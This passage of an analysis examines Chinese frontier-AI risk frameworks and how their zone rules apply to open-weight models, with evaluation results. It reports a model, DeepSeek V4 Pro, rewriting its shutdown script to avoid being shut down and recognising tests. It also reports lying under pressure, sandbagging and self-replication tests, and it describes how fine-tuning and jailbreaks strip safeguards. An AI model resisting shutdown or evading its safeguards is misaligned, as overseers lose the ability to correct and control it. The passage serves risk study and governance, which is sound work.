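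The most important qualification for open weights is that the suspension lasts only until the developer has adequately reduced the risk. Suppose a developer adds strong filters to a red-zone model, concludes that the hosted version now belongs in the yellow zone, and opens the service. If it later considers publishing the weights, it should reassess the model without the filters, which could return it to the red zone. The developer has to work this out from E-T-C analysis, because the three deployment rules do not include it.

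Even the green rule assumes some continuing contact with users. Once users have downloaded the weights, the developer depends on what they and outside researchers choose to report.

### A yellow-zone model, first hosted and then published

Tse and colleagues identify the yellow zone as where the general framework fails for open weights. The yellow-zone measures in Framework 2.0 are identity checks on users, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model. All three require the developer to control the connection between the user and the model.

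Suppose a developer finds that its new model lets people with modest security knowledge break into poorly maintained company networks much faster than before. The model cannot carry out an attack on a well-defended network, so the developer places it in the yellow zone. The developer launches a hosted service with all three measures in March and publishes the weights in June.

| Yellow-zone measure | Hosted service in March | Public download in June |
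|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Security firms prove who they are and get full access. Anonymous accounts get a restricted version. | Anyone can obtain the full model, including people the developer refused in March. |
| Input and output limits | Filters block requests for working attack code, and the API caps automated requests. | Users run the model without the filters, as often as their hardware allows. |
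| Oversight of deployment | The developer sees suspicious patterns, asks customers what they are building, and closes accounts. | The developer does not know who is running the model or for what purpose. |

The model is just as capable in June as it was in March. If the zone depends on capability, the model is still yellow, and the developer is now required to take measures it cannot carry out.

One could conclude that the developer should never have published the weights. The risk of a yellow-zone model was acceptable only because of the controls, and "controlled deployment" is hard to reconcile with a file that anyone can copy. On this reading, Framework 1.0 implicitly prohibits publishing the weights of yellow-zone models, which would be stricter than any promise Chinese developers had made by then.

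A developer could answer that the framework calls only for the mitigations available for its chosen release mode. For downloadable weights, these would be refusal training, documentation and perhaps a restrictive licence. What developers did in 2025 fits this looser reading. Thirteen of the eighteen models in the laboratory's first assessment had public weights, and the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. The weights of some yellow-zone models were therefore almost certainly public before the framework appeared.

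The stricter reading fits the words better, but a prohibition with such large commercial consequences should not depend on an inference from the word "controlled". A developer that publishes a yellow-zone model can fairly reply that no rule explicitly prohibited it.

Controls on hosted models are also imperfect. Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune these models, which can override the safeguards. Those companies can later disable fine-tuning, but the developer in the example lost that option in June.

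### What changed in Framework 2.0

The organisations behind the framework knew about the problem before they revised the framework. Concordia AI published a report on responsible open-sourcing of foundation models in April 2024, fifteen months before Framework 1.0. At the conference where the two organisations launched the framework, the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities.

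When the laboratory updated its test report in February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave four reasons for the update, including the changing balance between open and closed models. They cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, showing that open models handled about a third of the text it processed in late 2025. The figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic, so it excludes privately run copies of models, which are the hardest to oversee. Liu and colleagues wrote that the interplay of open and closed models had "fundamentally altered the threat model" and that strong open models now needed risk assessment more urgently.

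Framework 2.0 appeared five months later. Its structure is close to that of the first version, and the changes visible in the two organisations' descriptions are modest:

| Subject | Framework 1.0, July 2025 | Framework 2.0, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas with lines | Cyber offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion and manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion | Cyber offence; biological risks; chemical risks; large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation; loss of control |
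| Green zone | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Deployment with standard measures |
| Yellow zone | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorisation |
| Red zone | Suspend development, deployment or both | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

The shorter list of risk areas probably regroups the earlier one. Uncontrolled AI research, deception and self-replication are all ways people could lose control of an AI system, and Zhang and colleagues had already counted loss of control among the subjects of Framework 1.0's thresholds. Collusion has no obvious counterpart in the later list. The new name for persuasion is narrower, since it specifies "large-scale" persuasion and "harmful" manipulation. If the threshold narrowed in the same way, some models that the laboratory classed as yellow in 2025 could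 return to green, and the framework would then give their developers no reason to hesitate to release the weights.

The red zone sounds milder in 2026, because a restriction can be less severe than a suspension. This is weak evidence of a retreat, since Zhang and colleagues had already used the word "restrictions" for the first version, and the difference may come from the people summarising the framework. "Authorisation" in the yellow zone is potentially more important. If each yellow-zone deployment needs approval, the approver could allow a hosted service and refuse a download. Its value depends on whether the developer seeks separate approval for each release mode and whether the approver is independent of the team that wants to launch.

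Framework 2.0 did not solve the main problem with open weights. Tse and colleagues wrote that their own framework differs most sharply from Framework 2.0 on the latter's yellow-zone toolkit. They also wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, a judgment that covers both versions of the Shanghai framework.

Tse and colleagues were presenting a new framework, so they had an interest in stressing the gap it fills. But Concordia AI had co-written both versions of the general framework, so it was pointing to a limitation in its own work. The two organisations could have added separate release rules for weights to Framework 2.0. Instead, Concordia AI wrote a companion document with Z.ai that rewrites the three zones for open-weight models.

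There is a case for covering downloads in a separate companion. Framework 2.0 is for all developers, including those that never publish weights, and covering downloads in detail would have made it longer and more contentious. The drawback is that a developer can adopt the general framework without the companion. A company that adopted it between July and November 2026 had no companion to consult, and would have found a yellow-zone procedure designed for a hosted service.

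### Who is meant to use the framework

Concordia AI describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an example for developers and others to adopt. The framework is not binding on anyone, so the laboratory and Concordia AI cannot require DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company to assign its models to zones, and a company would not break any commitment by ignoring it.

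AI Frontiers instead describes the framework as a state-backed laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy". A company's own policy, such as Meta's, commits the company in advance and lets outsiders compare its releases with that commitment, whereas an industry-wide guideline does this only for developers that adopt it.

The laboratory is well placed to be the first, since it also makes models. In July 2025, it introduced SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained to weigh safety as it works through a problem, under the same "SafeWork" programme as the framework. It published the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The framework's yellow-zone measures offer little help with publicly downloadable models like this one.

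Neither of the laboratory's two assessments includes SafeWork-R1 or any other model of its own. The first covers eighteen models. Timing could explain the omission there, because the laboratory considered only models available by 10 July 2025, about two weeks before the conference. The second had a cut-off of 31 January 2026, months after SafeWork-R1 became public, and covers thirteen models from companies including Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent, OpenAI and Anthropic.

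The laboratory may have had a sensible reason. Both assessments were meant to cover the leading models of their time, and the laboratory built SafeWork-R1 by further training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model whose weights Alibaba had already published. The marginal risk of releasing a version with stronger safety training was probably small, and an assessment might well have put the model in the green zone for most risks. But the laboratory would have lost little by publishing that result. Publishing it would have given other developers a worked example of a decision under the framework to publish a model's weights, which is the step they most need to see.

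### The four questions for each version

1. **Is publishing the weights a separate decision?** In Framework 1.0, the zone rules refer to deployment in general. E-T-C analysis gives a developer grounds for assessing a hosted service and a download separately, but the rules do not make approval of one independent of approval of the other. Framework 2.0 adds authorisation in the yellow zone, which a developer could use for this purpose. Its yellow-zone measures still suit only a hosted service.

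2. **Is there a stated level of risk or capability?** Yes, in both versions, and this is their clearest advance on the AIIA's commitments. The lines name particular dangers, and each has consequences for deployment. They still leave a good deal to judgment, as the biological red line shows, and neither version has a separate line for open weights.

3. **Must a developer delay or withhold the weights?** In the red zone of Framework 1.0, yes, if the developer suspends deployment and does not count safeguards that a user could remove. Framework 2.0 prescribes restrictions on development and deployment, which would have the same effect if the developer applied them to every release mode. In the yellow zone, both versions call for control over the model without explicitly forbidding a public download.

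4. **Who decides, and does anyone outside learn of it?** The developer tests the model, chooses the zone and decides on release. The internal governance section of Framework 2.0 concentrates on risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability within the company. A well-run review board could stop a release that the product team wanted. But adoption is voluntary under both versions, so outsiders have no right to learn which zone a company chose for a model, or whether it considered the weights at all.

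## What the framework's tests found in models already released

Companies don't have to disclose the zones they choose for their own models, but both organisations behind the framework have tested other developers' models and published the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory did so in July 2025 and February 2026, and Concordia AI runs a monitoring service that compares leading models. By July 2025, models with public weights had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory found no model past a red line that year. Both of its studies covered only models that were already available, so neither could influence the decision to release them.

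### Eighteen models in July 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested eighteen language models, thirteen of which had weights anyone could download. Those thirteen included all eight Chinese models, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek, along with four from Meta and one from the French company Mistral AI. The five closed models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The laboratory included both kinds to compare their risks.

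| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model past the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge, and willingness to share it | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
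| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to another machine | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone assigned |

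Five of the eighteen models were closed. If the laboratory ran the persuasion test on all eighteen, "most" means that at least ten were in the yellow zone, so at least five models in that zone had public weights.

This result is a weak reason to withhold weights, however. When most leading models have crossed a line, releasing one more adds little risk, and a ban on releasing the weights of models past that line would have covered a large share of open-weight models. Crossing the line for biological weapons or cyberattacks would be a stronger reason, because fewer models have the relevant capabilities and the possible harm is greater.

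To replicate itself, a closed model would have to obtain a file that its developer guards, while an open-weight model could download its own weights from a public website. Eight of the eighteen models could reason step by step before answering, and four of those had public weights. The laboratory reported that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

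### From a test score to a zone

To place a model in a zone, evaluators must judge whether its score means it could contribute to a threat scenario. Biology shows how much this judgment matters.

The laboratory tested whether models could troubleshoot written procedures for biology experiments. It chose this skill because a model that finds mistakes in these procedures could help an untrained person build a biological weapon. A second test measured models' knowledge of hazardous biology, how well they reasoned about it, and how often they refused improper requests.

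The next step is to compare the scores with those of human experts. Concordia AI's monitoring service ran tests of the same kind and reported the results for the third quarter of 2025:

- In troubleshooting laboratory procedures, four models did better than human experts. One was OpenAI's o4-mini, which the laboratory had also tested in July.
- In planning experiments that copy DNA, two models did better than experts.
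- In questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 71.5, compared with 79 for humans.

These scores don't directly determine a model's zone. A model that outperforms experts at finding errors on paper might help a novice a great deal, but the novice might still fail for lack of materials, equipment or practical skill. The laboratory therefore left the question open for most models, and said a firmer claim would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Until that work is done, a cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow, while a less cautious one would treat it as green and could publish the weights.

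Refusals make it harder to judge whether a model's weights are safe to publish. In one of Concordia AI's biology tests, only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful requests, and 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent. More safety training can raise a model's refusal rate, and the model might then look safe enough for the green zone. But users who have the weights can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore consider what the model knows more than how often it refuses.

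### What changed in February 2026

For their update, Liu and colleagues tested thirteen newer models, seven of them with public weights. Six of the seven were Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The study also included two closed Chinese models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max, so some Chinese developers were by then withholding the weights of strong models. It included no DeepSeek models.

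The update covered five of the original seven areas:

- For cyber offence, the laboratory expanded its test of autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments. In separate hacking exercises, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of compiled software.
- For persuasion, ten new models tried to change the opinions of other models. The newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier generations.
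- For deception, the laboratory studied how flawed training data affects a model's honesty.
- For uncontrolled AI research, it examined agents that build up their own memories and tools. Safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection.
- For self-replication, it added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination.

The result on deception is the most relevant to open weights. When only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was bad, models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects. Companies and hobbyists routinely train published models further on their own data, and few can check every example. A developer might test a model, find it honest and publish it, and thousands of users might then run less honest versions without intending harm. A hosting company that alters a model for its own service can at least test the new version before customers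 use it.

Liu and colleagues also tested defences, some of which protect the target of an attack and so remain useful after the attacker has downloaded a model's weights. In one, an attacking AI system and a defending one compete, which helps the defender repair software flaws. In another, extra training makes models harder to manipulate, and it reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62 per cent.

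The update is less useful as a guide to release decisions than the first study. It did not retest biological and chemical risks, the area where the laboratory was least able to reach a conclusion in 2025. The 2026 overview table also lists the tests without assigning them zones, unlike the table in the first report. The update shows developers that models were becoming more persuasive and where they still failed at hacking, but its overview does not turn those findings into a deployment rule.

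### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from leading Chinese and foreign developers. It began with fifteen developers and four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It measures dangerous capabilities and safety, and reports a risk index for each area that reflects both. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low on the index despite being among the most capable.

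In the first report, the highest recorded index had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The most capable models were mostly closed, but across the wider field, open-weight and closed models were similarly capable and safe.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement is less reassuring for models with published weights, because users can remove many of those safeguards.

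On 12 August 2026, the newsletter reported a much sharper change, with risk indices up "severalfold" and multiple models past a "key threshold". The headline did not name the models or the threshold, so it is not evidence that a model with public weights had crossed one of the framework's red lines. A threshold on a risk index may not match a yellow or red line. Concordia AI had also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so new tests or a new way of calculating the index may explain part of the rise.

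### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a test of a single model that autumn, gives a clearer picture. DeepSeek commissioned the study and agreed on the fee with Concordia AI in advance, but did not review or change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and three competitors: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, which makes the study unusually relevant to open weights.

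V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws, which made breaking into systems easier, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it exceeded human baselines on some tests and could help users troubleshoot experiments and interpret DNA and protein sequences.

Concordia AI's published key findings do not place V4 Pro in a zone, but its cyber result matches the risk that the laboratory calls uplift, which means helping a human attacker. In July 2025, the laboratory had found no model past the yellow line in this area. V4 Pro had probably reached or come close to that line, and its weights were public. The evidence that it reached a red line is much weaker, because it failed to complete an attack alone.

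V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were also below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested. On a marginal-risk view, publishing it added little to what attackers could already download. By the same reasoning, each developer could publish any model no more capable than those its most permissive competitor has released, so this approach protects the public only if someone holds back the strongest model.

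The guardrails made a large difference:

- When testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- The guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.
- In tests in which the model could avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

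Concordia AI advised caution about the shutdown result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The misuse results matter more for deciding whether to publish the weights. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guardrails. Removing them would reduce protection most in biology, one of the two areas where Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse.

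### Testing after publication

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August and that Concordia AI published its assessment on 25 November. Users could therefore download the model for about fifteen weeks before they could read the results. If Concordia AI had placed V4 Pro in the red zone, DeepSeek could have restricted its own hosted service, but it could not have recalled the weights.

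Chinese developers often publish test results late. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

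The count exaggerates the problem in some respects, because it includes models from years when few systems had seriously dangerous abilities and does not separate downloadable models from hosted services. Companies may also have tested models privately and acted on the results. But outsiders cannot tell whether a private test delayed a release or changed its form, or check the developer's reasoning before the weights are public.

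Testing after release still has some value. Companies that host a published model can use the results to choose which filters to add, and defenders can learn which attacks to expect. The developer can also improve the next version. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424. But if the numbers in the names are release dates, the two versions came out less than four months apart, which is about how long Concordia AI's assessment took to appear. At that pace, a developer could publish its next model before receiving the full results for the previous one.

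Tests of closed models give open-weight developers earlier warning. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from Britain's AI safety institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of capability, open-weight developers may have a few months to prepare tests and decide how to respond if their next model does too. They would still need to test that model itself, because the estimate covers only cyber capabilities and the next open-weight model may close the gap faster.

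### What users could add by retraining

Even a test completed before publication could underestimate the danger if evaluators examined only the developer's version of the model. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an API, without access to its inner workings. It could switch off the additional guardrails and try to trick the model, but it could not alter the weights. An attacker who downloads the model can also alter its weights.

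Malicious fine-tuning can add skill as well as remove refusals. In the laboratory's 2026 hacking exercises, models often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at finding and correcting their own mistakes. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could train a model to do this better. The July 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence does not show that all thirteen downloadable models would have stayed below it after such training.

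The size of this effect varies, and retraining does not make every model dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described training the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model.

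## The open-weight framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al.), which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, includes, as a necessary step, that developers retrain their own model before publishing its weights to find out what attackers could make of it. It is a companion to Framework 2.0 and, unlike the earlier texts, has release rules written for downloadable models. Under these rules, a developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line. A model in the yellow zone gets a restricted or staged release, and the last stage may be a public download.

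Five of the contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. They kept the six stages of Framework 2.0 and checked each for measures that work only while the developer controls access. They replaced these with measures that a developer can take before releasing the weights or that other organisations can take afterwards. They write that the framework "does not offer definitive answers" on how to reconcile openness with safety.

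### Only models near the frontier

The framework covers open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match those of the world's most capable models. Tse and colleagues chose this narrow scope to focus on the releases with the largest risks and benefits, and to spare the many smaller open models extra procedures.

The framework doesn't specify how close to the frontier a model must be to be covered. The best open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a developer could dispute whether its model was covered. The scope also moves as the frontier advances. A model published in 2028 might be far more dangerous than anything available in 2026 and still count as "well below the frontier", a category for which the framework calls only for simplified evaluation and self-governance. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of dangerous ability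 would avoid this problem and still exempt small models.

### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues adopt the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0 without rewriting them. They change the point at which a model crosses a line, and argue that an open-weight model gets there at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They give a reason under each heading of E-T-C analysis:

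- **Deployment environment.** Nobody can monitor or cut off every user of a published model, so the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to harm.
- **Threat source.** Publication gives the model to every kind of attacker at once, and the developer cannot admit some users and exclude others.
- **Enabling capability.** A developer can judge a hosted model as customers will use it, with filters and refusals in place. For open weights, it has to judge the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the model by retraining it.

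Suppose, for example, that a developer decides a hosted model needs stronger safeguards once it scores 70 out of 100 on a hacking test. If retraining typically adds eight points, an open-weight model that scores 62 at release would typically reach 70 after retraining. The developer should then set the limit for open-weight models below 62, at perhaps 55, because it will have no way to detect abuse or close accounts.

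The two deductions have different causes, and the framework does not separate them. A developer that retrains its model and measures the result has already accounted for the eight points. It might conclude that it has done everything the lower threshold requires, and leave out the second deduction.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the hosted service works. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed models have weaknesses too, and that outside volunteers may find threats in open models that a company would miss. They suggest this work could allow higher thresholds for open weights over time, but they give no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be initially.

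### Four kinds of actor

The lower threshold rests partly on who can modify the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish at least four types of actor:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tools, including published jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.
- **Skilled developers** have a single powerful machine and public tools for retraining. One such tool is LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.
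- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model, edit it directly and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

These groups help one another. A professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download without special skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The cost of retraining a very large model is therefore a weaker barrier than it seems, since only one group has to pay it. Other users still need hardware that can run the altered model, or a host that will run it for them.

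The framework ranks four types of attacker by technical skill and resources, but not by expertise in the field where they want to do harm. A strong team of software engineers may know nothing about growing a virus, and a trained virologist may need only a copy of the model that someone else has altered. Zhang's Tsinghua University thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), treats prior knowledge of the field as one of six separate attributes, along with technical sophistication, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang found that developers often don't state their assumptions about such attributes, which makes their test results hard to compare. A developer using the framework would have to add these details before it could design a test.

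### Societal resilience

Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration, societal resilience (R), to the three in E-T-C analysis. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. Their examples of ways to build it include teaching people to recognise false information, strengthening network security, and requiring DNA suppliers to check what customers order. A model crosses a threshold when its environment, threat sources and capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb.

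The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society". This is sensible in principle, because a model that can hack does less damage where hospitals and companies patch their software quickly. It is harder to apply to open weights, because they become available to every society on the same day. A developer could judge the risk by well-defended companies at home while attackers use the model against poorly defended hospitals abroad. A cautious developer would judge it by the least prepared society, but the framework does not require this.

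Publishing the weights can also improve resilience, since defenders can inspect the model, adapt it and run it on their own systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another expert, Papadatos, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

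Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Tse and colleagues leave the question open, saying the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain new capabilities. A developer should therefore not count a benefit to defenders until it has evidence that they have received it.

### The zone rules

The framework keeps the green, yellow and red zones but changes what each one means for a developer that wants to publish weights.

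| Zone | When a model belongs there | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that users might retrain to remove refusals or cause harm. | The developer publishes them, with baseline safety practices and documentation, and follows the effects through whatever feedback it can get. |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the model take protective measures. | The developer restricts or stages the release. It can give access to vetted researchers and auditors, open the model for specific uses, or offer it through an API while it evaluates a release of the weights. |
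| Red | The model has crossed a red line for a particular danger. | The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has re-evaluated the model. |
| Red, after publication | The developer or others discover that a published model belongs in the red zone. | Nobody can reverse the release, so only responses across the wider ecosystem remain. |

A model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests cannot qualify under the green rule, since the developer must also consider copies of the model that no longer refuse them.

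For yellow-zone models, the framework removes the contradiction in Framework 2.0, which prescribed identity checks and API filters for models that anyone might download. A developer can now keep a yellow-zone model on its own servers and decide later whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of such a staged release, which ended with Z.ai publishing the full weights.

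Concordia AI and Z.ai do not say what a developer has to learn before it moves to the last stage, so a yellow-zone developer could wait a few weeks, learn nothing new and publish the weights. Watching customers use a hosted service reveals common forms of abuse but shows little about what people could do by retraining the model. Casper and colleagues describe a more informative stage, in which users retrain the model through the developer's API while the developer watches what they attempt.

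Under the red rule, the developer suspends the release. This is clearer than the corresponding rule in Framework 1.0, which let a developer suspend "development and/or deployment". But the open-weight framework sets no minimum suspension period and does not specify what must change before a second evaluation can reach a different result.

If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the main remaining controls belong to distribution platforms and companies that run the model for others, which can restrict access, check their customers' identities and monitor use. Developers can share warnings, and researchers can try to trace altered copies back to the original. These measures slow the model's spread, but people with private copies can ignore them. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

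### Worst-case analysis and OpenAI's study

The framework calls for two kinds of analysis before a developer publishes a model's weights. In worst-case analysis, the developer or an auditor attacks the model as a determined user might, with full access to its weights and internal workings. Retraining is the most obvious method, but attackers can also edit parts of the model, compress it, merge it with another model or adjust its internal signals while it runs. Ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

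The framework's main example is the study OpenAI conducted before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. In the framework's terms, this attacker falls between a professional team and a well-resourced actor.

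They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. First, they rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and its general abilities held up. They then trained it separately in two fields:

- For biology, the model learned to search the web while answering questions. It also practised on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes.
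- For hacking, it practised on 264 competition exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden text.

In biology, the retrained model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on a test of practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

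Training models to hack had little effect. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, a threshold in its safety policy that, for biology, means giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the retrained one. OpenAI published the weights after its internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model stayed below "High".

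The study is good evidence that a developer can carry out worst-case analysis before release, but weaker evidence about the true worst case. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small and its tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by giving the model the biology texts OpenAI had removed. The hacking result is also less informative now, because the model failed mostly through general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too soon, and models have since improved greatly at long tasks. A developer in late 2026 could not assume that retraining would again add so little.

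Few developers had followed the example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

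Concordia AI's own assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published the same month as the framework, did not include such tests either. Retraining such a large model would probably have made the assessment much more expensive, which is a practical obstacle for any outside evaluator.

### How long safeguards survive

The risk that remains after a model's weights are published depends on how much retraining its built-in protection can withstand. Researchers often measure this durability in training steps, where each step adjusts the model slightly after it processes a batch of examples.

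Protections that developers add late in training perform poorly. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can undo refusal training and "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, within dozens of training steps. The inventors of newer defences often report much better results, but even the best of these defences fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. An attacker might complete thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker does not have to write the harmful training examples, because the model can produce them.

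A model that resists jailbreaks is not necessarily harder to retrain. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but warned that people who run such models themselves can still get around the safeguards.

Data filtering is more promising. The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8 per cent of the main training set. A more selective version had a small AI classifier check some of these documents again, and used less than 1 per cent of the computing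 power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly on questions about biological threats, and were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Their unrelated abilities had not suffered. However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. The attacker in OpenAI's study could use far more computing power, and frontier models are many times larger than these.

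Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models performed well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, could reduce this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The added danger may be limited in such cases, since a person who can find the right text can also read it without the model.

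OpenAI got a less encouraging result. It roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The findings are compatible if a model can learn most of a subject from half the material. A developer would then have to remove nearly all of that material, and would lose some harmless biology as well.

Filtering, the framework's most durable protection, may be of little use against hacking, one of the dangers that Chinese developers are most likely to face. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best on whole scientific fields, and they consider it an open question whether it can limit skills that attackers and defenders share. Cyber offence was one of Concordia AI's two greatest concerns about V4 Pro.

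Tse and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences, including separate filter models, which can at least prevent accidents, and training that makes safeguards harder to remove. They also mention building dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model and withholding that part at release, which researchers have tried only at small scale. They conclude that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for hosted models. A developer that moves a model from red to yellow after adding refusal training would be relying on one of the weakest of these defences.

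### Marginal-risk analysis

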